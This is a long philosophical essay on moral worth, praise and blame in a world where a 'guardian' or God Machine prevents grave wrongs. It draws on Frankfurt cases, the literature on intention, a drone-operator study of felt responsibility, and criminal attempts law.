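To develop her own solution, Isserow imagines that you dive into dangerous rapids to save your poodle, and someone refuses to praise you because you would not have done it for a Great Dane. This objection is silly even if it is true. But if he says you would not have done it without an audience, he gives us a reason to withhold praise. Isserow thinks the difference lies in what each remark reveals about your actual motives. If you needed an audience, you were acting for admiration and not for the poodle's sake. On her view, what you would have done in other circumstances is only evidence of why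 you acted as you did.

A good motive is not quite enough for moral worth. Isserow's example is Cara, who badly wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she has to donate to famine relief. She tosses a coin to decide, and donates because of how it lands. Her motive is good, but she does the right thing by luck. Isserow concludes that for an act to have moral worth, a person must care about its rightness, or about what makes it right, for its own sake, and must also do the right thing competently. Drawing on Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement, she takes competence to require justified beliefs about what one is doing, but no special skill and no guarantee of acting well next time.

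A guardian could make Cara's kind of success certain without making it more competent. Imagine an inspector who wants to do her duty but cannot tell whether it requires refusing a bribe, so she tosses a coin and refuses because of how it lands. With a guardian watching, she would have refused however the coin landed. Her refusal was inevitable, but she contributed only a good intention and a coin toss. By contrast, the inspector who thinks about the families acts on a good reason to believe she should refuse. Her refusal would be no more accidental without the guardian.

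### Must a good motive be firm?

In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) thinks that what people would have done matters more than Isserow allows. She agrees with Arpaly that a praiseworthy person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, but adds that the person must also be someone who would do it for those reasons in a range of similar situations. Above this threshold, the more such situations there are, the more praise the person deserves.

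Fearnley first argues that praise comes in degrees. Arpaly has her own explanation for this, which is that praise depends on the strength of the moral concern that led to the act. She describes one philanthropist who keeps helping people through a severe depression, another who helps only while she has no serious problems, and a third who gives to a charity on a whim because it called when her credit card was within reach. All three act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise because she cares the most. In later work with Timothy Schroeder, Arpaly tied praise to the strength of the desire a person actually displays in the act.

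Against this, Fearnley imagines two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to charity for good reasons. Lola gives hers at once. Kirke paces for hours, longing to spend the money on himself, before he gives it away. Fearnley supposes that Kirke's desire to do good has a strength of 50 and his desire to keep the money 49, while Lola's desire to do good has a strength of 40 and nothing opposes it. If praise depends on the strength of the desire to do good that each displays, Kirke deserves more. Fearnley thinks this penalises Lola for not being tempted. She would say Kirke deserves very little praise if he would have kept the money had he been hungry, irritable or unable to find his banking details.

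Fearnley's second argument concerns mixed motives. A politician volunteers at a food bank because she wants to help and because it is good for her career, and either motive alone would have been enough. If good reasons are all that moral worth requires, she deserves praise. But suppose she would have stayed at home if the newspapers had planned to call her a hypocrite for it. Fearnley argues that she then did right only because both motives happened to favor volunteering. To decide whether she deserves praise, we have to ask how often her wish to help would have been enough when it conflicted with her career.

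Fearnley has to explain why some situations count and others do not. Aisha runs a marathon for charity but would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start, and nobody thinks less of her for that. Fearnley answers that only comparatively normal situations count, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. A broken ankle at the start of a race is unusual, and so is a dog that needs rescuing at the same moment as a group of strangers.

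Isserow had also argued against tests of this kind using the example of parents who make great sacrifices for their children. Isserow holds that they deserve praise, even if we suspect that the same devotion would lead them to wrong other people's children. Fearnley replies that her test covers only situations in which the sacrifice would still be right, and that devoted parents would probably make it in most of those.

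### Two inspectors and a slightly larger bribe

Suppose a developer offers £50,000 each to two inspectors, Ruth and Owen. Both think about the families who would live in the flats, decide that their safety settles the matter, and refuse. The guardian would have made either of them refuse if they had been about to accept, but it doesn't need to act. Without the guardian, Ruth would still have turned down any sum, but Owen would have taken £55,000.

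Isserow has no reason to call Owen's refusal accidental, because Owen cared about the families and had good grounds for thinking he should refuse. Singh would agree, since he denies that credit depends on how reliably a motive leads to right acts. Both can accept that the two refusals have moral worth, whatever Owen would have done for another £5,000. Fearnley needs to know how Owen would have responded to other offers. That depends on whether we imagine the guardian as present or absent, and on how it would have stepped in.

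| | £50,000 (the actual offer) | £55,000 | £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with or without a guardian | Refuses for the families' sake | Refuses for the families' sake | Refuses for the families' sake |
| Owen, without a guardian | Refuses for the families' sake | Accepts | Accepts |
| Owen, with a guardian that simply forces a refusal | Refuses for the families' sake | Refuses, but not for their sake | Refuses, but not for their sake |
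| Owen, with a guardian that revives his concern | Refuses for the families' sake | Refuses for the families' sake | Refuses for the families' sake |

If we looked only at whether Owen would refuse, the guardian's presence would make him as steadfast as Ruth. Fearnley avoids this result when the guardian would simply force a refusal, because she also requires him to refuse for the right reasons. She has more trouble with a guardian that, like the God Machine, would change his motives. If the guardian would have revived Owen's concern for the families whenever it weakened, he would have refused every offer for their sake, and so would even the most corrupt inspector under the same guardian. Fearnley could answer that the revived concern would not be Owen's own, but that answer already leaves out the guardian's contribution.

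Her reason for using the test also supports leaving the guardian out. She wants to find out how far a good act was due to the person's motive and how far it was due to the surroundings, which include the guardian. However, her rule about normal situations implies that we should keep the guardian in, because where a guardian has watched everyone for generations, a situation without one is highly abnormal. The rule works well for bad weather and broken ankles, but we should make an exception here, because otherwise the test would partly measure the guardian. We should probably suppose that the guardian fails on this one occasion without anyone's knowing. If we instead imagined a world that had never had a guardian, Owen might have grown up with quite different motives.

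We can run the test this way even if Levy is right that an idle intervener can change a person's capacities. A guardian may well change what Owen is able to decide, but if it has never interfered with his mind, it has not changed how much he cares about the families.

With the guardian left out, Ruth deserves more praise than Owen on Fearnley's account. Whether Owen deserves any depends on how many normal offers he would have refused. If developers in his city usually offer about £10,000, he would have refused nearly all of them and easily passes Fearnley's threshold. If they usually offer £500,000, he would have refused hardly any and may deserve no praise. It seems odd that the usual size of a bribe in his city could make this difference when his thoughts and decision are the same in both cases.

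It also matters why £55,000 would have been enough. Owen may care so little about the families that any decent sum would outweigh his concern. Or he may care about them as much as Ruth does but need the money far more, perhaps to pay for his daughter's operation. To use numbers like Fearnley's, suppose Owen's concern for the families has a strength of 50, his desire for £50,000 a strength of 49, and his desire for £55,000 a strength of 51. Suppose a third inspector is so rich that money hardly interests him. His concern for the families has a strength of only 5, but the largest possible bribe would tempt him with a strength of 1. He would refuse in far more situations than Owen, yet Owen's refusal looks more admirable.

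Fearnley's test measures how far a person's concern exceeds the temptation against it, not how much he cares. Her verdict on Kirke is persuasive because he is tempted only by a wish to treat himself. When the temptation doesn't reflect badly on the person, as in the operation case, Arpaly's emphasis on the strength of concern gives a better answer.

The two sides may be closer than they appear. Fearnley uses what people would have done to measure how strong their actual motives are, and does not think it gives their acts moral worth in itself. Isserow likewise treats it as evidence about actual motives. They still disagree about whether a weak motive makes an act less worthy or is only a flaw in the person's character, and thus a matter of virtue. On either view, a guardian that stays idle does not change the strength of Owen's concern.

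### Schindler's other possible lives

Owen was also lucky. If the developer had offered a little more, the guardian would have had to make him refuse, and he would have earned no credit for it. Philosophers use the term "circumstantial luck" for luck in the situations a person faces. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, examines it through the life of Oskar Schindler, a businessman who set out to profit from the Second World War and ended up saving hundreds of his Jewish workers from the Nazis.

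Schindler could easily have led a different life. If he had been born in another era or gone into another line of work, he would probably have had no chance to rescue anyone. One of the people he later helped nearly shot him when they first met. Learning that the Nazis were murdering Jewish children seems to have spurred him to act, and without such experiences he might have remained a profiteer. According to his biographer Thomas Keneally, his estranged wife said that he had done nothing astounding before the war and had been unexceptional since.

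Sorensen asks how much these other possible lives should affect how we judge the real one. One extreme view is that only what Schindler actually did counts. Another is that his actual conduct counts for nothing, much as a driving examiner might ignore how someone drove on a particular day and look only at a standard test. Sorensen thinks that what Schindler did and what he would have done both matter, but that the actual situation counts for more than any other single situation, a view he calls moderate actualism.

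To show that the actual situation carries extra weight, Sorensen imagines two women, Veronica and Wendy, near a drowning toddler, with trees blocking their view. Either would attempt a rescue if she saw the child. The wind happens to part the trees for Veronica, so only she is moved to act. Sorensen thinks Veronica deserves more praise, even if the "toddler" turns out to be a large doll.

Sorensen uses other examples to argue that what people would have done counts too. Xavier and Yves both rescue a child, but Xavier would have done so in every similar situation, while Yves would have done so only in this one. Sorensen thinks most people will admire Xavier more. Zander would be cruel in every situation except the actual one, in which he happens to be kind to a stranger. If moral worth depended only on actual conduct, this fluke would make Zander morally worthy.

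Sorensen gives no exact weights, but suppose an actual refusal earns an inspector four points, and each of ten similar situations adds a point if she would have refused in it and subtracts one if she would not. Ruth, who would have refused in all ten, scores 14. If Owen would have refused in only three, he scores 4 + 3 − 7 = 0. Sorensen would also give more weight to the situations closest to the actual one, and a bribe of £55,000 is very close.

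Sorensen, however, is evaluating something broader than Isserow is. In a second version of the story about Xavier and Yves, the rescue is extremely dangerous and neither attempts it, but Sorensen still ranks Xavier far higher because he would have attempted any safer one. Neither has rescued anyone, so there is no right act whose worth we could compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* separates judgements about whether someone's character is good from judgements of praise and blame, and the verdict on Xavier seems to be about his character. The same may be true of the verdict on Zander. We can praise his one act of kindness, if he did it for the right reason, and still think he is a terrible man.

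A guardian would make some kinds of circumstantial luck matter less. Without one, Owen would have endangered families for money if he had been offered £55,000. With a guardian over decisions, he would still have refused the larger offer, and would only have lost the credit for refusing by himself.

But a guardian that acts on temptation could also be a source of bad luck, because it would stop some inspectors who would have resisted. On Isserow's account, their forced refusals have no moral worth. Sorensen could give these inspectors some credit for what they would have done. So might Fearnley, who ends by asking whether a person has to succeed in doing right. In her example, a ceiling falls in and kills Lola just before she clicks to donate, although Lola would have donated in every normal situation. Fearnley's account denies Lola credit, and Fearnley admits that some readers will find this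 too harsh. If they are right, the inspectors whom the guardian stopped too soon have a similar claim to credit.

If a guardian had prevented the Nazis' murders, Schindler would have lost more than the credit for a single decision. He would have had nobody to rescue, and would probably have remained an unremarkable businessman with a taste for risk. Sorensen could still give him some credit for the rescue he would have carried out in a worse world, though less than he earned in the real one. That credit might be small, because Sorensen suspects that Schindler would have attempted a rescue in relatively few of his other possible lives.

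## Does it matter that people know the guardian is there?

An idle guardian does not change how much an inspector cares about the families in the flats. But unlike Jones, she knows it is ready to intervene, and that knowledge may affect what she does. Frankfurt's argument requires that whatever makes an act unavoidable plays no part in bringing it about, and a guardian could play a part just because people know it is there.

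### Three men under threat

Before he introduced Black, Frankfurt discussed three cases in which Jones knows about the threat against him. In each, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. Frankfurt thought Jones's responsibility depends on how far the decision and the threat each led him to act.

The first Jones is unreasonably stubborn. Once he decides to do something, he does it whatever the consequences, so he ignores the threat and is fully responsible. The threat still left him alternatives, because if he had decided to do something else, he would have done it and suffered the penalty. His case is therefore not a counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP).

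The second Jones panics, forgets that he had already made up his mind, and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks he may be fully responsible for his earlier decision, which may also be relevant to his character, but that he is hardly responsible for the act.

The third Jones takes the threat as seriously as any reasonable person would, and would have given in to it if he had not already decided to do what it demanded. But he acts only for his original reasons. Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult to know this about anyone, since someone in that position might also act on both motives at once. If we did know it, we should judge him as we would if we had never heard of the threat.

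The third Jones knows about the threat and is still responsible, so Frankfurt cannot have thought that responsibility depended on ignorance. A defender of PAP could object that the third Jones was still able to defy the threat and suffer for it. Frankfurt did not try to work out how strong this objection was, and moved on to the example of Black to avoid it.

The objection does not apply to a guardian over decisions, because such a guardian does not threaten a penalty that someone could choose to accept. The first Jones's stubbornness would be useless against it. If a nurse knows about this guardian but ignores it as completely as the first Jones ignored the threat, she really has no alternative to sparing her patient, but she does not spare him because of the guardian. This makes her a better example for Frankfurt's purposes than any of the three men.

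Frankfurt's third case is also less helpful because its Jones made his decision before anyone threatened him, and acts on it afterwards. A woman who resolved at twenty never to hurt anyone could be in the same position if the guardian arrived when she was thirty. Her granddaughter has known about the guardian for as long as she has known what murder is, so if her restraint is her own, something other than an earlier decision must explain it, such as her concern for other people. That concern can explain her conduct just as well, but we can no longer point to a time when she had made up her mind and the guardian did not yet exist.

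### Only because she had to

Frankfurt's replacement for the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) says that people are not morally responsible for something they did only because they could not have done otherwise. A man whom the guardian steers away from murder is therefore not responsible for refraining. When people know about the guardian, it can also be the reason someone refrains even if it doesn't intervene, because she believes there is no point in trying.

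The nurse on night duty stands to inherit money from her patient. If she decides not to kill him because he trusts her, the principle does not apply, whether or not she knows about the guardian. It does apply if she holds back only because she knows that she could not succeed, even though the guardian has done nothing to her.

The nurse may think both that he trusts her and that it would never work. Frankfurt kept the word "only" in his principle for people like this, so she does not lose her responsibility just because she thought of the guardian.

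The principle identifies some people who are not responsible, but it does not show that everyone else is responsible or deserves credit. According to accounts of moral worth, that depends on a person's reasons. Together, the principle and these accounts imply that someone who knows about the guardian keeps her credit as long as a good reason of her own moved her and would have been enough without the guardian. If her concern for the patient was too weak to stop her by itself, and she also needed the thought that trying was pointless, she may deserve some credit but not full credit.

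The freedom lovers in Savulescu and Persson's story take courses so that the God Machine never has to alter their minds. Their case shows why we need both requirements. Nothing forces them to take the courses, so the principle does not excuse them, and they are responsible for improving themselves. But they enrol because they know about the machine. If all they want is to keep a computer out of their heads, they are not doing it for the sake of anyone they might have hurt, so the improvement has little moral worth.

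### A notice on the door

Persson and Savulescu told Harris that you can stay freely in a locked room, but their argument relied on your not knowing about the lock. They wrote that the lock does not affect your deliberation "because you are not conscious of it", and that your state of mind could be exactly the same as that of someone who correctly believes she can leave.

Now suppose a notice on the door says that it is locked until morning. Their reply no longer works, because you are aware of the lock and your state of mind differs from that of someone who thinks she can leave. The notice also spoils their second version, in which you never check the door.

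Frankfurt's point about explanation still holds when people know about the guardian, because it never relied on their ignorance. Suppose a woman spends the night with a dying friend on a ward whose doors she knows lock at ten. She hardly thinks about the doors, and she would have stayed if they had been open. She plainly deserves credit for comforting her friend. She also deserves credit for staying, but a defender of PAP would attribute this to her earlier choice to come before ten, knowing she would be there all night, and someone born under a guardian never had such a choice.

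Harris answered Persson and Savulescu with examples of secret losses. In one, someone cancels your passport without telling you. You never travel, but you were proud of the passport and the freedom it seemed to give you. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can choose when to die, and the God Machine swaps the pills for sugar. In a third, the machine comes to dislike Italian and removes your knowledge of it while you sleep, and you die without ever having occasion to speak it. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that nobody had harmed you so long as you never found out.

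He seems right about that, but his examples are about freedom and harm, so he needs a further argument to reach a conclusion about credit. If you stay at home to nurse your mother, the cancelled passport does not make this less kind. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* complains that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters, though he clearly ties it to both autonomy and virtue. In *Enharrisment*, their last reply to him, Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept that the God Machine undermines freedom. They argue that it might still be justified, because we must balance freedom against other values, such as well-being.

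Harris's examples also change if people know what they have lost. The ill people who hoard painkillers want reassurance, and they have it while the swap is secret, though it is false. If they knew about the swap, they would lose the reassurance too. A public guardian doesn't deceive anyone in this way, and few people take comfort in being able to commit murder.

### Intending the impossible

If people know that the guardian always prevents murder, they may be unable to intend one. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young questions whether the God Machine is intelligible, given established views about how beliefs, desires and intentions are related. In the 2012 story, the machine steps in once someone has formed the intention to kill, but people know that they cannot succeed. Many philosophers think that nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible. If they are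 right, nobody who believes in the machine can form the intention to kill, so there is no intention for the machine to act on.

Even if people knew about the guardian, it would still have to stop some attempted murders. Someone might forget about it in a rage, doubt that it existed, or think he had found a way around it. For everyone else, knowing about it would be enough to prevent murder. They would not intend to kill anyone because they would know they could not succeed, and they would earn no credit for not doing something they knew was impossible.

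The objection depends on its claim about intention, which philosophers dispute. *Impossible Intentions*, by Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, describes several positions. Robert Audi held that you can intend an act only if you believe you will probably do it, while Alfred Mele required only that you not believe you will probably fail. On either view, someone who trusted the guardian to prevent murder could not intend one. Elizabeth Anscombe, however, thought that someone could be as certain as possible that they would break down under torture and still be determined not to.

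Buckwalter and his colleagues tested how people outside philosophy use the concept of intention. In their first experiment, 540 people each read one of five stories, about a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowned swimmer, a heroin addict, a physicist with an unsolved proof or a man whose car had broken down. Each character said that something was impossible but that they would do it anyway. In a second set of stories, the character believed it was possible. Participants rated whether the character intended to do it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25 when the character thought it was impossible and 6.32 when the character thought it was possible, both well above the midpoint of 4.

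The second experiment used only the physicist, Sabrina, who believes that her proof is impossible. When participants had to say whether or not she intended to solve it, 94% said that she did. When the options were "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", 46% chose "actually does intend", which is no better than chance. In the third experiment, the researchers added a sentence in which Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and 82% then chose "actually does intend".

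These results are evidence against the claim that, under the ordinary concept of intention, we cannot intend what we believe is impossible. They are less helpful for understanding murder under a guardian, because all five characters have something to gain by trying and none is trying to hurt anyone. The researchers also warn that participants may not have fully accepted that the outcomes were impossible, and they do not claim that such intentions are common or rational. A man who was furious with his brother might therefore intend to kill him despite the guardian, but someone who wanted an inheritance and planned carefully would have no reason to form such an intention.

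People could also attack each other without expecting to succeed. Under a guardian over acts, a man could swing an axe at his brother to show how much he hated him, confident that it would never land. Young considers how an intended victim would feel if he knew about the machine. He might feel no fear, or only the kind people feel at a horror film or on a roller coaster, but he would presumably learn that the other man wanted him dead. Young thinks this may be a reason for the machine to step in before the two men confront each other. The attacker would be to blame for the attempt, and anyone who could have made such a gesture but chose not to could deserve a little credit.

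### Deliberating about a closed option

Even if the nurse cannot intend to kill her patient, she might still consider whether to. Kapitan, in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, takes deliberation to be practical reasoning aimed at choosing a course of action. He argues that we deliberate only if we assume that we can either perform or refrain from each act we are considering, and that the choice is up to us. We may be mistaken about this. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, describes John, who is deliberating about whether to leave a room that he does not know is locked. John cannot leave, so van Inwagen denies that he has free will then, but he is still deliberating. If we tell him about the lock, then on Kapitan's view he can no longer deliberate about leaving.

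We might weaken Kapitan's requirement and say only that a person cannot deliberate about an option she believes is closed to her. Someone who fully trusts the guardian still cannot deliberate about whether to kill her patient, because she believes that option is closed.

She can still ask herself whether killing the patient would be wrong, how he would feel if he knew what she was thinking, and what she would do if the guardian broke down. Under a guardian over acts, she can also deliberate about whether to try. Under a guardian over decisions, she can conclude that his trust in her rules out killing him, but if she believes the matter is already settled, she cannot regard her conclusion as settling it. She differs in this from Jones, who thinks the choice is his. On Frankfurt's argument, credit depends on the reasons that actually lead to an act, and it is harder to say that her conclusion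 led to anything if she never had a decision to make. Her concern for the patient may still explain why she looks after him as she does.

How much of this applies depends on exactly what people know. They could know that a guardian prevents grave wrongs without knowing which acts it counts as grave. A building inspector might not know whether the guardian would stop her from taking a bribe to approve dangerous wiring. She could then deliberate in the ordinary way, and if she refused for the families' sake, she would be in much the same position as Jones, or as the occupant who has never tried the door. Persson and Savulescu's second version of the locked room fits her case well, but not the case of someone considering murder, which everyone would know the guardian would prevent.

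A guardian with clear rules would leave less room for deliberation than one with vague rules. That is an odd reason to want vague rules, though, and they would leave potential victims unsure whether the guardian would protect them.

Most people already do not deliberate about murder. *When is the will free*, a set of lecture notes on van Inwagen, gives his argument that we have no choice about avoiding an act we regard as indefensible. He argues that we choose freely only when it is not absolutely clear to us what to do, as when duty conflicts with inclination. The notes treat one step as especially contentious, namely that a person has no choice about whether regarding an act as indefensible will keep him from doing it. But if van Inwagen is right, a nurse who regards killing a patient as indefensible has no free choice about it, even in a hospital without a guardian. Public knowledge of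 a guardian would mainly end deliberation for people who were in some doubt, and they are the people most likely to have done wrong.

Young holds that a person is responsible only if she is aware of at least one available option that is morally better or worse than what she does. Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet under a guardian that allows minor wrongs. The nurse knows that she could ignore her patient's bell all night, which would be worse than looking after him. But Young thinks that people under the God Machine could not earn praise for abstaining from gross wrongs. To reach that conclusion, he needs a stricter condition, that a person deserves praise for avoiding a wrong only if she is aware that she could commit that same wrong.

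### Three nurses

Beatriz, Callum and Denise work on the same ward and know that a guardian is watching. Each has looked after a rich patient who left them money, and none has killed him.

It never occurs to Beatriz to kill him. She knows about the guardian, but it has no influence on how she treats him, and she would do nothing differently if she learned that it had broken down. She may not deserve much credit for not killing him, since she never considered it and so had no particular reason for not doing it, but this would be equally true without a guardian. She does deserve credit for her kindness to him, and the guardian's presence doesn't reduce it.

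Callum wants the money and would have given the patient an overdose if he had thought it would work, but he sees no point in trying. Frankfurt's principle applies to him directly, since he spares the patient only because he cannot do otherwise. If Young is right about intention, it may even be misleading to say that he refrains, since he has given up on the idea as he might give up on winning the lottery without a ticket. In a world without guardians, fear of prison might have kept him from murder, and he would have deserved no credit there either. Publicity therefore makes his restraint easier without reducing the credit he deserves.

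Denise wishes her patients well, but she has stopped checking their doses because she relies on her guardian to prevent unintentional killings. Persson and Savulescu mention that we may imagine the God Machine preventing these as well as deliberate ones. Denise's guardian has never had to step in, because her doses happen to have been right.

Denise is the hardest of the three cases for Frankfurt's argument. The guardian has never touched her or the syringe, but she would have checked every dose if it had not been there. So we cannot remove the guardian, as Frankfurt removed Black, and expect everything to happen as before. His principle does not excuse her either, because she could easily have checked and nothing made her stop. If the guardian never misses a fatal error, her carelessness does not make her patients more likely to die. But a guardian that prevents only grave harm might let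 through a dose that makes someone sick for a week, and Denise is to blame for running that risk. When all goes well, she deserves less credit for her patients' safety than a nurse who checks.

Relying on a guardian isn't always careless. Another nurse might rely on it to catch fatal errors and spend the time she saves sitting with a frightened patient, while still checking for the smaller errors it would let through. She does this partly because the guardian is there and partly because she cares about the patient, so it would be unfair to treat her like Denise.

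Knowing about the guardian can also add to what people deserve credit for. Cyr conceded that someone who knows about an intervener can genuinely choose whether to leave things to it. A nurse who knows that the guardian would catch a fatal mistake, but checks anyway because she thinks her patients are her job, is taking trouble she could have avoided, whereas without a guardian, checking would be the least we expect of her.

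### Operators with one button

People under a guardian might also feel less responsible than they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how people felt after an AI system had restricted their choices. They analysed answers from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all.

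A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. One group could select any of the six actions, and the other groups could select four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was among those available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", from 1 to 7. They also rated how responsible the system and its developer were, and whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented it or could have foreseen it.

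The number of options made a large difference to how responsible participants felt (H = 98.87, p < .001). H measures how much the groups differ when all their answers are ranked together. By a standard conversion, this value means the number of options accounted for about a third of the variation in ranks. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt they had known less about it. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. Ratings of the AI system did differ between the groups with one option and six, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

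The last video illustrates how felt responsibility can differ from actual responsibility. People with six options could choose how to fail and people with one could not, but nobody in any group could have prevented the crash. If responsibility for the crash required the power to prevent it, as van Inwagen's principle about results implies, none of them was responsible, and the groups should have felt the same. They evidently judged by how much choice they seemed to have. Faas and colleagues mention another likely mistake, which is that participants treated the AI system as a moral agent, contrary to most philosophical accounts of moral agency.

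The participants with one option may still have been right to feel less responsible. The system had left them only one button to press, apart from rejecting everything, which could not have helped. On Frankfurt's principle, someone who presses a button only because there is no other has an excuse. Beatriz does many things for her patient, and the guardian chooses none of them. She is therefore closer to the participants with two or four options, who had lost only unsafe actions and felt as responsible as people who had lost none. This suggests that people would not feel less responsible for their lives in general if a guardian removed only the worst options. It does not show how they would feel about the particular choices that the guardian had closed.

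The study also used a simulation with no real consequences, and it measured responsibility for a failure, not whether participants thought they deserved credit for the drones they landed safely. It also gives little reason to expect many people like Denise. Participants with one option decided faster than the others, which is expected when there is only one button to press, but the reasons participants wrote down after each decision showed that they had stayed engaged throughout.

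## What happens to the people who are stopped, and can anyone tell who they are?

Jones keeps his credit in Frankfurt's example because Black does nothing. If Jones had twitched, showing that he was about to decide otherwise, Black would have forced the decision on him, and Jones would have deserved no praise for it. A guardian would put some people in that position. Suppose Anton is about to decide to poison his brother, and a guardian that controls decisions makes him decide against it. He refrains only because he could not do otherwise, so Frankfurt's narrower principle implies that he is not responsible for refraining. His restraint also has no moral worth, because it did not come from any concern of his own for his brother.

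The guardian might work by giving Anton a sudden tenderness for his brother. He would still earn no credit, since the guardian gave him the motive in order to make him refrain. But suppose the tenderness lasts, and a year later he resists the same temptation without help. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* quotes Thomas Douglas's definition of a moral enhancement, an intervention we can reasonably expect to leave someone with better motives than he would otherwise have had. If the guardian could have expected the tenderness to last, its intervention meets this definition. Anton has a better claim to credit for his second refusal, because he deliberated and nobody interfered. Someone who thinks people deserve credit only for acting on motives they helped to form would still object.

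### Blame for an inclination, a decision or an attempt

Whether Anton deserves blame depends on how far he got. A guardian over decisions stops him before he decides to kill anyone. Tal and Tierney say a wrong act has "moral counterworth" when the person deserves discredit for doing it, and Anton has not done the wrong act. But if he spent weeks nursing his grudge and picturing the funeral, he is to blame for that. If the thought of murder came to him during a quarrel, it may reflect something about his character, but he has done nothing to deserve blame.

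The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives a reason to be cautious about blaming Anton for the decision he was about to make. In a passage Lippke quotes in *Attempts and Renunciations*, Duff argues that the state should be slow to coerce people on the grounds that they are likely to do wrong, since this treats them as if the reasons against it will not guide them. He thinks this requirement is categorical, so we may not weigh it against the harm that coercion would prevent. A guardian over decisions treats everyone it stops in the way Duff objects to. Persson and Savulescu would answer that the victims matter more. That may justify stopping Anton, but it doesn't make him guilty of something he hasn't done.

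Under a guardian over acts, Anton decides to commit murder, and he is to blame for that decision even if the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) is true. But we cannot also blame him as if he had carried out the plan, because he might have abandoned it, as people sometimes do even at the last moment. Under a guardian over outcomes, he carries out the plan and does everything a successful poisoner does. Philosophers disagree about whether a murderer deserves more blame than someone whose attempt failed by luck, but the guardian's antidote does not make Anton's intentions or conduct any better.

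The God Machine may act just after a decision and erase the person's memory of it. In that case Anton did decide to kill his brother, and he can be to blame for that decision without remembering it, much as a drunk driver can be to blame for a crash he cannot recall.

### Crimes that could not have succeeded

Courts already judge people whose crimes had no chance of success. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which applies in England and Wales, someone is guilty of an attempt if he intends the offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it, even if the offence was impossible. The court judges his intention by the facts as he believed them to be.

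American lawyers drafted a similar rule in 1962 for the Model Penal Code, a model for state criminal laws. The code's section on attempts, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, also judges people by the circumstances as they believed them to be. It requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, such as lying in wait for the victim, that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in *Com. v. Henley*, published by Justia, read the section as abandoning the defence of legal impossibility, so a man who buys a watch he wrongly believes to be stolen can no longer defend himself by arguing that buying it was legal.

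Under either rule, Anton would be guilty of attempted murder if he did not know about the antidote, but not if he had only decided to poison his brother. Under a guardian over acts, whether he was guilty would depend on how long the guardian waited before stopping him.

Police sometimes arrange for a crime to fail. In November 2010, Mohamed Osman Mohamud pressed a button on a mobile phone, believing it would set off a van full of explosives near a Christmas tree lighting ceremony in Portland, Oregon. FBI agents posing as terrorists had given him a fake bomb, according to the Associated Press. They had watched him closely for months, according to the Department of Justice's *Oregon Resident Convicted in Plot to Bomb Christmas Tree Lighting Ceremony*. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a 30-year sentence. More recently, Skyler Philippi planned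 to attack an electrical substation in Nashville with a drone and what he believed were explosives. The Department of Justice's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* reports his guilty plea.

Mohamud's lawyers argued that he had neither the means nor the intention to commit terrorism until the agents persuaded him. Prosecutors replied that he was already becoming radicalised, and that only the FBI had prevented him from committing terrorism. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Mohamud* (Owens, 2016). According to Techdirt's *Convicted FBI Sting Target Challenges Investigation, Domestic Surveillance; Ends Up With Nothing* (2016), the court had concerns about the government's behaviour but accepted that a reasonable jury could have found him predisposed to the crime.

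Anton would have no such defence, because a guardian does not offer people poison or talk them into using it. But the central question in the dispute was what Mohamud would have done if the FBI had left him alone, and a guardian over decisions would have to answer that question about everyone it stopped. It would have to act before the person had decided anything, whereas the jury heard 14 days of evidence about a man who had already pressed the button.

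The FBI also needed Mohamud to believe that the bomb was real. People would know about a guardian, so a rule that judges them by their beliefs would protect many of them from conviction. A man who swings an axe at his brother, sure that the guardian will stop the blow, does not believe that his brother will die. A court might convict him of making a threat, but it would struggle to find that he intended murder. The law of attempted murder would apply mainly to the few who expected to succeed.

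There would also be less reason to punish them. People often justify punishing attempts on the grounds that it deters people from trying again and keeps dangerous people off the streets. If a guardian reliably prevented murder, potential victims would hardly need this protection, and anyone who still wanted to punish Anton would have to argue mainly that he deserved it.

### People who would have pulled back

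A guardian that acts early will sometimes stop people who were not going to do anything wrong. Criminal law has a version of this problem. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to someone who takes a substantial step towards a crime but then abandons it completely and voluntarily. The defence does not cover someone who stops because the police have arrived or who is waiting for a better opportunity.

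In one of Lippke's examples, a man hides with a rifle in the weeds outside his business rival's house. The rival comes out onto the porch, but the man picks up the rifle and walks away. If the police had arrested him a minute earlier, he would have deserved the same defence as he does after walking away, but he could hardly have proved he was about to leave. Lippke considers such people unlucky and accepts that the law will punish some of them undeservedly. He thinks they can't complain much if they had fair warning not to come so close to harming others.

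This seems reasonable for a man with a rifle. It is much less reasonable for someone whom a guardian stops at the first strong temptation, because people can avoid lying in wait outside a house, but they often can't avoid being tempted. The guardian could still be right to stop her if the alternative was to let others commit murder, but it would owe her at least an admission that she might have resisted.

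### Believing that one chose well

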